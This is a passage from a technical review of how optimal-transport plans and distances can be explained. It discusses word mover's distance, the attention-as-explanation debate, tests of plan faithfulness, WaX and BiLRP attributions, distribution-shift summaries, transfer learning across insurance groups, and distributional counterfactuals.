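The plan did worse on the first choice, the match a user would notice most. A likely reason is that the mass constraints require every region to send its mass somewhere, so a region that fits a phrase well may be matched partly with other words. In any case, agreement with boxes drawn by people measures whether matches are plausible.

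The plan also accounts for little of the score that ranks captions and photos. The score is

Σ_words (similarity to the best region) − λ × (transport distance),

where λ is 1.5 for one data set and 0.1 for the other. Suppose all the similarities for a ten-word caption rise by 0.1. The first term then rises by 1, because it adds up the words. The transport distance is a weighted average and falls by only 0.1, which adds 0.15 to the score in one data set and 0.01 in the other.

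Even so, adding transport improved most of the results. In one comparison, the model ranked a correct caption first for 69.3% of photos, up from 63.1%, but ranked the correct photo first for 48.4% of captions, down from 50.5%. Yuan and colleagues think transport also helped train better vectors for words and regions. As in the hospital model that recommends procedures, transport can improve training without explaining the final output.

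### Are the matches needed?

In the hospital study, averaging the embeddings worked about as well as transport. *Re-evaluating Word Mover's Distance* examines whether transport helps the classifier that made it popular for text. Kusner and colleagues had compared the word mover's distance with raw word counts, which make a long document look different from a short one on the same topic. The word mover's distance avoids this because it divides the counts by document length.

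The 2021 paper gives the word counts the same advantage by turning them into shares that sum to one. It then adds up the absolute differences between the shares in two documents. The table shows the average error of a nearest-neighbour classifier on the eight original collections, relative to the error with these shares.

| Distance | Relative error |
|---|---|
| Raw word counts | 3.93 |
| Word shares | 1.00 |
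| Word mover's distance | 0.92 |
| Word shares, with more weight on rare words | 0.86 |
| Word mover's distance, with more weight on rare words | 0.80 |

Converting counts into shares reduced the error by a factor of 3.9, and adding transport then reduced it by a factor of only 1.09. The collections also contained many duplicate documents, some with conflicting labels. Without the duplicates, the advantage of transport shrank to about 5%, or 2% when both methods gave more weight to rare words. According to the paper, the remaining advantage is real.

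The comparison isolates the effect of the costs because the distance between word shares is itself a transport distance. The paper proves that it equals the transport distance when the cost is 2 between any two different words and 0 between a word and itself. Replacing the embedding distances with this uniform cost removes all of the model's information about which words are related, but the classifier lost little accuracy on average.

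Changing the costs can change individual predictions even if it makes little difference to accuracy across a whole hospital. Admission A's nearest neighbour is B under the original costs. Under the uniform cost, A is at distance 0.4 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 1.0 from B and 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 from E, so E becomes the nearest neighbour. The choice of costs therefore determines this patient's label.

The paper also explains why the two distances are so similar for text. In an embedding with 300 dimensions, most pairs of word vectors are nearly at right angles, so most words are about equally far apart. A plot of the distances between matched words in neighbouring documents has one peak at zero, for identical words, and another near one, for almost all other pairs. The word mover's distance is therefore roughly proportional to the mass that the documents don't share.

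For example, "Obama" is 1.17 from "President" and 1.34 from "band". This difference is small enough for the shared word "greets" to outweigh it, so "Obama greets" is closer to "band greets", at 0.67, than to "President speaks", at 1.08. A reader of the plan would probably pay most attention to a match such as "Obama" with "President", even though an unrelated word would be only slightly farther away.

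When the researchers reduced the embeddings to five dimensions, the distances no longer resembled those computed from word shares, but the classifier made more errors. A second set of 300-dimensional embeddings gave much the same result as the first.

Costs learned from labels could matter more. On medical abstracts, *Supervised Word Mover's Distance* had an error of 34.3%, compared with 44.1% for word shares. But it also learned a weight for each word, and giving rare words more weight reduced the error with word shares to 37.8%. To measure how much the learned costs contribute, researchers would have to keep the learned weights and replace only the costs.

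### What the attention debate adds

Researchers have asked similar questions about attention weights since 2019. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested the weights on a range of tasks, including predicting from a hospital discharge summary whether the patient has diabetes. The models were recurrent networks, which read a text word by word, so the vector for each word also contains information about neighbouring words.

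Jain and Wallace first removed one word at a time and compared how much each removal changed the prediction with that word's attention weight. They scored agreement between the two rankings of words, with 1 meaning the same order and 0 meaning no relationship. The average was about 0.4 for the diabetes task and 0.05 to 0.14 for distinguishing hockey posts from baseball posts. Attention weights agreed much more closely with a gradient-based measure of importance in a simpler model that processed each word separately. For diabetes, that agreement was 0.68 in the simpler model, compared with 0.38 to 0.47 in the more complex one.

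Jain and Wallace then kept the trained model and changed only the attention weights. Shuffling the weights often had little effect on the prediction. A search often found very different weights that changed the prediction by no more than 0.01. The main exception was patients whom the model identified as diabetic. They suspect that a few words in these patients' notes are such reliable signs of diabetes that the model has to attend to them.

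Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, object that this search chose new weights separately for each text. No trained model had produced those weights, and many weightings of a long text can give the same output. They also argue that an explanation can be useful without being the only one possible.

"Attention is not not Explanation" first tested whether the models needed attention at all. With equal weights for all words, the F1 score fell from 0.78 to 0.71 on the diabetes task, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on a news task. The paper dropped the news task, since weights that a model doesn't need can't explain much. It also compared eight models trained from different random starting points to see how much attention varies when no one tries to change it. For patients without diabetes, it varied a lot.

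Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained whole models to make the same predictions as the original with different attention weights. On the diabetes task, one model had the same F1 score as the original although its weights differed substantially. But these alternative weights were less extreme than those of Jain and Wallace, and usually less useful than the original weights. A simple model without access to context, given fixed weights, had an F1 score for diabetes of 0.75 with the original weights, 0.50 with weights from a model trained to differ and 0.40 with equal weights. The original weights therefore contained information about the words, even though other weights could produce the same predictions.

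An attention layer outputs a weighted sum of word vectors, and in a long text many sets of weights give the same sum. In *On explaining with attention matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) try to remove this ambiguity by discarding the part of the weights that doesn't affect the sum. They call the rest efficient attention. In tests on four datasets, discarding that part hardly changed the predictions, while using clearly different efficient weights changed them much more.

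Efficient weights can be negative, despite the claim that they never are. For example, if three words have the values 0, 1 and 2 and the weights 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the method changes the weights to about 0.82, 0.33 and −0.15. The weighted sum is still 0.03, but a reader can't interpret −0.15 as a share of the model's attention.

### Where plans differ from attention

A transport plan is harder to manipulate than attention weights. Shuffling its entries usually violates the required row and column sums, and an alternative with the right sums can't have a lower transport cost than the optimal plan. For an exact plan, the dual potentials give the extra cost of any such alternative. The question is therefore whether a very different plan has nearly the same cost.

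The prediction sets a natural limit for "nearly". Admission A is at distance 0.55 from B and 0.60 from E, so a one-neighbour classifier would give the same label with any plan from A to B that costs less than 0.60. The potentials imply that each unit of mass moved from diabetes to hypertension adds 2.5 to the cost, and each unit moved from hypertension to diabetes adds 1.5. All plans that cost less than 0.60 therefore move between 0.38 and 0.43 from diabetes to kidney disease, close to the 0.40 in the optimal plan. In this case, no very different plan would support the same prediction.

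The tied version of the bronchitis example is the opposite case, because very different plans have the same total cost.

Naim and Asher's approach would handle this tie correctly. If it kept only the part of a plan that affects the masses and the total cost, it would turn all the tied plans into a table with 0.25 in every cell, which shows that the distance doesn't depend on how the codes are paired. But the method would remove too much from larger plans. For two records with 50 items each, the original plan has 2,500 entries, yet the masses, costs and distance would completely determine the reduced table, so it would contain nothing specific to the matches the solver returned.

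### A protocol for testing plans

These studies suggest a sequence of tests, starting with the one that takes the least work. Before running any of them, researchers should check how the model uses the plan. If the score contains other terms, as in the systems for faces and captions, researchers should report how often removing the transport term changes the prediction. If removing it rarely changes the prediction, the plan can't explain much.

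#### Replace the costs

The next test replaces the learned costs with a uniform cost and compares the predictions. *Re-evaluating Word Mover's Distance* did this on text, comparing accuracy. A more demanding version shuffles the embeddings among the codes, so that diabetes might get the embedding of pneumonia. This keeps the range of distances but removes their connection to what the codes mean.

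Researchers should compare the plans as well as the predictions. If the plans barely change after the shuffle, they mostly reflect the masses. The plan from A to B, for example, would not change under any such shuffle, because it is the same under every metric on its three codes. If the plans change but the predictions don't, the particular matches had little influence on the output. In 2026, Naumann and colleagues ran a related control by shuffling the known movements they gave to ReshapeOT.

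#### Delete the top matches

If a plan identifies the items that matter, deleting them should change the prediction more than deleting random items with the same total mass. Researchers have to solve the transport problem again after each deletion, because the remaining masses grow and can be matched to different items. The table shows the result for admission A.

| Admission A | Distance to B | Distance to E | Predicted label |
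|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.55 | 0.60 | B's |
| Without diabetes | 1.15 | 0.60 | E's |
| Without hypertension | 1.10 | 1.40 | B's |

Diabetes contributes more than hypertension to the distance between A and B, but deleting either code roughly doubles that distance, so the distance to B would not by itself show which code matters more. The label changes only when the diabetes code is deleted, which shows that diabetes matters more. A real test would repeat this for many patients and compare how often the label changes after targeted and random deletions.

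The deletion test also has to match what the display highlights. If the display highlights items that two records share, deleting them should increase the distance between the records. If it highlights the items that contribute most to the distance, deleting them should often reduce it. For example, without the wrist fracture, admission G has the same codes and masses as F, and the distance between them falls from 2.83 to 0.

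For images and sentences, researchers should cover the patch or remove the word in the original input and compute all the vectors again. If they only delete the item's vector, the vectors of neighbouring items may still contain some of the same information.

Swanson and colleagues came closest to this by testing whether the matched words were sufficient for the prediction. None of the image and caption studies above compared targeted deletions with random ones.

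#### Retrain the model

Researchers should also train the model several times from different random starting points and compare the plans for the same test records. Wiegreffe and Pinter's comparison of eight models is a better template than the hospital study, which compared only accuracy.

One way to measure the agreement between two plans is to add up the smaller of their two entries for each pair of items. The result is 1 for identical plans and 0 for plans with no matches in common. Shared items can inflate this number. If two records share half of their mass and both plans leave it in place, the agreement is at least 0.5 even if the plans differ on everything else. It is better to count only the mass that moves and to compare the result with the agreement between plans from randomly reassigned costs. Agreement no higher than this baseline is not evidence that training finds the same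 relationships each time.

#### List the near-optimal plans

The last test is to look for other plans that would support the same prediction. For a one-neighbour classifier, these are the plans whose cost is below the distance to the nearest record with a different label. The linear programs that check for ties can also compute the range of mass that such plans move between each pair of items. For A and B, the display could then show "0.38 to 0.43 from diabetes to kidney disease" instead of "0.40".

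A range can be wide because the plan is close to a tie, or because the competing record is so far away that even a high-cost plan would leave the label unchanged. Researchers should therefore also report the range for a small fixed increase in cost. None of the studies above reports such ranges for its displayed plans, although computing them requires no retraining or human participants.

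## Explaining a transport distance by features, groups and populations

The plan between admissions A and B moves 0.4 from diabetes to kidney disease at a cost of 1 per unit, but it doesn't show which features of the two codes account for that cost. Plans between large data sets are also too big to read. A plan between two hospitals with 1,000 equally weighted patients each has a million entries, at least 1,000 of them positive.

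### Dividing a distance among features

WaX, the method that Naumann and colleagues use to attribute a distance to pairs of points, can also divide it among features. Each item has to be a list of numbers, x_k in the first record and y_l in the second. WaX solves the transport problem, holds the plan T fixed, and treats the distance W as the result of two steps:

z_kl = ‖x_k − y_l‖,

W = (Σ_kl T_kl z_kl^p)^(1/p).

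It then works backwards through these steps. With straight-line distances, each pair of items gets the share

R_kl = W × T_kl z_kl^p / Σ_kl T_kl z_kl^p,

and each feature i gets a part of every pair's share, in proportion to its squared difference:

R_i = Σ_kl R_kl (x_ki − y_li)² / z_kl².

The pairs' shares and the features' shares each add up to W, a property Naumann and colleagues call conservation. They adapted the backward steps from layer-wise relevance propagation, which explains a neural network's output by passing it back through the layers. They start from the plan rather than the dual potentials because the potentials, which measure sensitivity to mass, make it harder to see the direction of a difference between two items.

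Suppose each diagnosis code has two features, with kidney disease at (0, 0), diabetes at (1, 0) and hypertension at about (−0.38, 1.45). These positions reproduce the original distances of 1, 1.5 and 2. With p = 1, WaX divides the distance between A and B as follows.

| Match | Share of the distance | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes to kidney disease | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
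| Hypertension to kidney disease | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| Total | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.14 |

The first feature accounts for about three quarters of the distance between A and B, but the second feature is the reason B is nearer to A than E is. The distance from A to E is 0.60, of which the first feature contributes 0.28 and the second 0.32. Compared with the distance from A to B, the first feature's contribution is 0.13 smaller and the second's is 0.18 larger. B is therefore nearer by 0.05, and this difference decides the label.

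The shares are easy to use when the features are measurements such as age or blood pressure, but the coordinates of an embedding usually have no individual meaning. If all three codes rotate anticlockwise by 45 degrees around kidney disease, every distance and every plan stays the same, but the totals for the two features change from 0.41 and 0.14 to 0.31 and 0.24. Rotating the output of a learned linear map L also leaves every distance unchanged, so which coordinate gets the largest share can be an accident of training.

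### Testing the shares

Holding the plan fixed is harmless for very small changes to the items, but removing a whole feature can change the plan. Naumann and colleagues tested whether the shares are still valid when whole features are removed. They ranked the features by share and computed the distance twice, once with only the top features and once without them, solving the transport problem again each time. The score averages the difference between the two distances over every possible number of top features, and higher is better.

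The evaluation compared WaX with three simpler methods on six data sets and five versions of the distance. The table shows the scores for the robot-failure data, which have 90 features.

| How the method ranks features | p = 1 | p = 2 | p = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between the two averages | 0.06 | 0.64 | 4.81 |
| Change in distance when one feature is removed | 1.48 | 1.73 | 8.29 |
| Distances between matched items, ignoring p | 1.48 | 1.17 | −0.68 |
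| WaX | 1.48 | 1.73 | 8.33 |

With p = 1, the third method is equivalent to WaX. With p = 10, a few large movements dominate the distance, and the third method can miss them because it ignores p. Its negative score means that the features it ranked highest accounted for less of the distance than the others. Removing one feature at a time worked almost as well as WaX but took 10 to 94 times as long, depending on the data set. In all 30 comparisons, WaX was within 0.01 of the best score.

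This test of faithfulness shows that the shares describe the distance, but not whether the distance describes what happened to the data. Naumann and colleagues examined that question with hourly measurements whose true movements they knew, as they later did for ReshapeOT. Here they took the earlier and later readings from different days, so that the method could not find the true pairs. The table shows how closely each method's feature shares agreed with the true ones for a six-hour gap, where 1 is perfect agreement.

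| Method | Air pollution | Household electricity | Low-energy building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal share for every feature | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.65 |
| Difference between the two averages | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| WaX with the optimal plan | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| WaX with every reading matched equally to all others | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.69 |

For electricity, WaX with the optimal plan did worse than giving every feature the same share, and much worse than using a plan that ignores the costs. A household's consumption probably changes so erratically that pairing the most similar readings understates some of the movements. WaX takes the plan as given, so this error carries over into its explanations. ReshapeOT is meant to correct the plan by adjusting the costs to known movements.

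### Finding the directions of change

An extension called U-WaX replaces the original features with new directions in the data. It applies to the distance with p = 2, whose square is the sum of the squared movements along any set of perpendicular directions. In the simplest case, U-WaX looks for the single direction that accounts for most of the distance, which is the leading eigenvector of

Σ_kl T_kl (x_k − y_l)(x_k − y_l)ᵀ.

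U-WaX finds the directions in which the plan moves mass. Unlike principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, it ignores variation that both data sets share. Another setting gives more weight to the largest movements, which helps separate changes that affect only some of the items.

Naumann and colleagues used this method to compare 10,000 photos from each of two collections of faces, CelebA and Labeled Faces in the Wild. They represented each photo by its embedding from CLIP, a network trained on images and text together. The main direction accounted for about 26% of the distance, and the photos and words most closely related to it suggested that Labeled Faces in the Wild has fewer young women. Together, 100 directions accounted for 84% of the distance and revealed smaller differences, including glasses, tennis equipment and photos with more than one person.

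These names are plausible interpretations of the directions, based on the strongest matches and the nearest words. The directions also depend on CLIP. A network that placed faces with glasses closer to faces without them would give that difference a smaller share for the same photos.

Another application of WaX can be judged more objectively, by a classifier's accuracy. Naumann and colleagues used WaX to find features that differed between photos from different sources, such as a shop's website and a webcam. Removing these features made a nearest-neighbour classifier more accurate when it used labelled photos from one source to classify photos from another. They ranked features for removal by their share of the transport distance and by how much they varied within the sources, because using the share alone worked less well on unscaled data.

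### Reaching inside the embedding

WaX traces a distance back only to the numbers used to compute it. If those numbers come from a neural network, a user may also want to know which words or pixels produced them. *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (Eberle, Büttner and colleagues, 2020) introduced BiLRP, which addresses this question for models that measure similarity by the dot product of two embeddings.

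In a linear model, feature i of the input has a vector w_i, and the embedding is the sum of these vectors weighted by the feature values. The similarity of two inputs x and x′ is then

Σ_ij (w_i · w_j) x_i x′_j,

so each term belongs to one feature of the first input and one of the second. Suppose the vectors are (1, 0) for "insulin", (0, 1) for "fracture" and (0.8, 0.6) for "glucose". A note with "insulin" and "fracture" has a similarity of 1.4 to a note with only "glucose". Of this, 0.8 comes from insulin and glucose and 0.6 from fracture and glucose. The second term would alert a doctor to a questionable relationship in the embedding, which a single similarity score would hide.

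For a deep network, BiLRP passes the similarity back from pairs of neurons in one layer to pairs in the layer below, until it reaches pairs of input features. Storing all these pairs would take too much memory. Eberle and colleagues show that explaining each coordinate of the two embeddings separately and then combining the explanations gives the same result. In networks with rectified linear units and no bias terms, the contributions add up to the similarity.

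The correct explanation for a real network is rarely known, so Eberle and colleagues wrote a similarity function with a known explanation and trained a network to reproduce that function. They report that BiLRP explained the network better than a baseline that uses second derivatives, which become noisy in deep networks. They also applied BiLRP to an image network and to a model that compares historical astronomical tables.

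BiLRP can show why a learned cost is low, which a transport plan can't. But it explains one pair of embeddings at a time, and the plan may still not match a low-cost pair if other matches give a lower total cost. When the costs are squared distances between embeddings, the plan depends only on their dot products, which BiLRP can explain. The transport distance also depends on the lengths of the embeddings, which would need a separate explanation.

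### Summarising a plan by features or groups

Kulinski and Inouye (2023), in *Towards Explaining Distribution Shifts*, address the size of plans between data sets by replacing the plan with a simple rule that moves each item of the first data set to a new position. The ideal rule keeps the movements small and brings the moved items close to the second data set. Searching for it directly is slow, so they first solve the ordinary transport problem and then approximate its solution.

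A sparse rule changes only the k features whose averages differ most between the data sets. In those features, it either shifts all items by the same amount or gives each item the values of its optimal match. Selecting by averages can miss a feature that rises for half of the items and falls for the other half.

A cluster rule divides the items into k groups and shifts each group by its own amount. Clustering the two data sets separately could produce groups that don't correspond, so Kulinski and Inouye pair each item with its match and cluster the pairs.

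They measure the fit of a rule by

PercentExplained = 1 − W²(moved data, second data set) / W²(first data set, second data set),

where W² is the squared transport distance with p = 2. Suppose half of a hospital's patients stay 2 days and half stay 12, and a year later half stay 3 days and half stay 15. The squared distance is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 9 = 5. Adding the average increase of 2 days to every stay gives 4 and 14 days, at a squared distance of 1, so this rule explains 80% of the change. But neither group's stay rose by 2 days. A cluster rule that adds 1 day to short stays and 3 to long ones explains 100%.

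Kulinski and Inouye show the trade-off between simplicity and fit on 443 benign and 239 malignant breast tumour samples with nine features.

| Rule for turning benign samples into malignant ones | PercentExplained |
|---|---|
| Shift four features by the same amount in every sample | about 50% |
| Shift all nine features by the same amount in every sample | nearly 80% |
| Move every sample to its own match on all nine features | 100% |

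The last rule fits perfectly because it is the transport solution again, with a separate movement for each sample to read.

A high score doesn't show that a rule matches the right items. In the hospital example, a rule that turns 2-day stays into 15-day stays and 12-day stays into 3-day stays also scores 100%, because the score compares only the final distributions. Kulinski and Inouye prove that infinitely many maps can turn one distribution into another, and choose among them by assuming that items move as little as possible.

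This assumption affects the analysis of US census data on men and women. The average chance of a high income was about 20 percentage points lower for women. With four clusters, the largest gap was among middle-aged people with about a bachelor's degree, where the chance fell from nearly 100% for men to 38% for women. Income was one of the features used to form the clusters, so this group consists almost entirely of men with high incomes. The data contain too few women with high incomes to match them all, and the plan has to match the rest with women with lower incomes. The fall to 38% therefore results partly from this forced matching, and it doesn't measure the income gap between men and women of the same age and education.

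Simple rules can also leave most of a change unexplained. For online comments about women and about men, shifting the ten most useful words by the same amount in every comment explained 2.8% of the difference. Letting the amounts vary between comments raised this to 16.8%. Readers can tell from the score how much of the difference an explanation misses, but not what it misses.

All these scores depend on the ground distance. Kulinski and Inouye warn that squared straight-line distances can mislead if the features aren't scaled to match what the user considers important. Measuring one feature in smaller units gives it more weight in the plan, in the clusters and in PercentExplained.

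### Comparing groups of patients

Transport plans between populations can also transfer predictions from one group to another. Li, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Transport-based transfer learning on Electronic Health Records*, compare patients with different types of health insurance. Their model predicts length of hospital stay rather than which treatments patients receive, although they present the method as a way to detect disparities in treatment.

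In one comparison, they train a linear model on patients with private insurance, using the diagnosis codes of each admission. They then compute an unbalanced, entropically regularised plan between patients on Medicaid, the US programme for people with low incomes, and the privately insured patients. Each Medicaid patient i moves to the weighted average of the matched patients,

Σ_j T_ij y_j / Σ_j T_ij,

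where y_j is the embedding of private patient j. The model for private patients then predicts the length of stay at that position. Because the model is linear, the prediction equals the weighted average of its predictions for the matched patients. The plan therefore decides whose predicted stays count, and by how much.

Averaging matched patients can produce a profile that doesn't resemble any real patient. If the plan matches someone equally with a patient who has only heart failure and a patient who has only a fracture, the average has half of each diagnosis. More regularisation makes both these averages and the predictions more alike.

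Li and colleagues count a stay as significantly reduced if the predicted stay is at least 300 hours (12.5 days) shorter than the actual one. The table shows the share of such admissions.

| Patients' actual insurance | Model used for the prediction | Significantly reduced stays |
|---|---|---|
| Medicaid | Private | 13.1% |
| Private | Medicaid | 9.5% |
| Medicare | Private | 9.0% |
| Private | Medicare | 10.5% |

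The last figure is for the comparison with Medicare, the programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, although the text names Medicaid. The two directions differ by 3.6 points for Medicaid and 1.5 for Medicare. Li and colleagues conclude that disparities are larger between Medicaid and private insurance.

A good transport plan is not enough to support that conclusion. If a model predicted ten days for everyone, every patient who stayed at least 22.5 days would count as having a significantly reduced stay, whatever their insurance, and the percentages would only show how common long stays are in each group. Applying each group's own model to its patients would show how much of the 13.1% comes from this effect. The conclusion also depends on patients with similar codes being equally ill, although codes leave out much about severity, income and home circumstances.

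Li and colleagues prove an upper limit on the prediction error in the new group. It adds up three terms:

- the error of the original model on the new patients,
- a transport term, which grows with the distance between the groups and the mass left unbalanced,
- the average difference between the true relationships of codes to stays in the two groups.

In the insurance experiments, the third term was about 10⁸ and the transport term about 1. Li and colleagues take the small transport term as a sign that the method is suitable. But a limit this large can't guarantee accurate predictions, and estimating the third term requires the actual stays of the new group. The benchmarks are better evidence. In the comparisons between insurance groups, databases and hospitals, the method had a lower median error than five of the six alternatives, though one of those five, transfer component analysis, was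 more accurate between age groups.

### Changing a population to change its predictions

Counterfactual explanations usually alter one record until the model's output changes. In *Distributional Counterfactual Explanations With Optimal Transport*, Cao, Nilsson and colleagues (2024) instead ask how a population would have to differ for the model to give a desired distribution of outputs. For example, a bank could look for a group of loan applicants that is similar to its current one but that the model rates as mostly low risk.

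The method starts with a slightly altered copy of the real applicants and changes it step by step to reduce

(1 − η) × (distance to the real applicants) + η × (distance from the predicted risks to the target risks).

At each step, the search computes the optimal plans for both terms, holds them fixed, and changes the applicants' features in the direction that lowers the total. It also adjusts η to give more weight to the distance with less room below its limit or, if both exceed their limits, to the one that does so by more. The search succeeds only if both distances, with an allowance for sampling error, are within their limits.

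Predicted risks are single numbers, so the output plan pairs them with the target risks in order of size. Suppose three applicants have risks of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and the targets are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The plan lowers every applicant's risk, even though 0.2 and 0.3 are already among the targets, because when differences are squared, several smaller movements can give a lower total than one large one, as in the earlier example with three codes on a line.

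The distance to the real applicants is a sliced Wasserstein distance, which projects the data onto many random directions and averages the squared transport distances along them. This makes it practical for data with many features, but each direction has its own plan, and different plans can match the same applicant with different people. In conference slides for *Distributional Counterfactual Explanations With Optimal Transport*, co-author You (2025) lists the information in the transport plan as an open problem.

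In an example with 100 German loan applicants, the average predicted risk fell from 31.3% to 17.5% while the feature distributions stayed similar. On a larger set of credit data, the method got the desired prediction from a neural network in 98% of cases, at a transport distance of 0.20 from the original data. GLOBE, a method that shifts whole groups, achieved 96% at a distance of 8.52. But GLOBE scored much better on a different measure of how much the features changed (3.3 compared with 22.9, where lower is better), so the ranking depends on what counts as a small change.

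The result describes the model, and using it as a plan of action requires further assumptions. In the German example, the method could change every feature, including age, which a bank can't alter. Even for features that people can change, lowering the predicted risk lowers the real risk only if the model has learned a causal relationship. The confidence limits account only for sampling error, so they don't cover either assumption.

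The original method also needs the model's gradients, which decision trees and many other models for tabular data don't provide. *DISCOVER* (Gu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement by proposing many altered populations and keeping the one with the lowest total. With the plans fixed, the total is exactly the sum of one contribution per applicant, and the method alters only the k applicants with the largest contributions. In the example with three applicants, the one with a risk of 0.6 contributes 0.09 of the 0.11 in squared differences, or 82%, so the method would alter that applicant first.

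The method recomputes the plans after each round, so the contributions stay current as the population changes. The contributions still depend on how the designers scale the features. If they give age differences more weight, the search will tend to keep ages fixed and change loan amounts instead, even though the lending model is the same.
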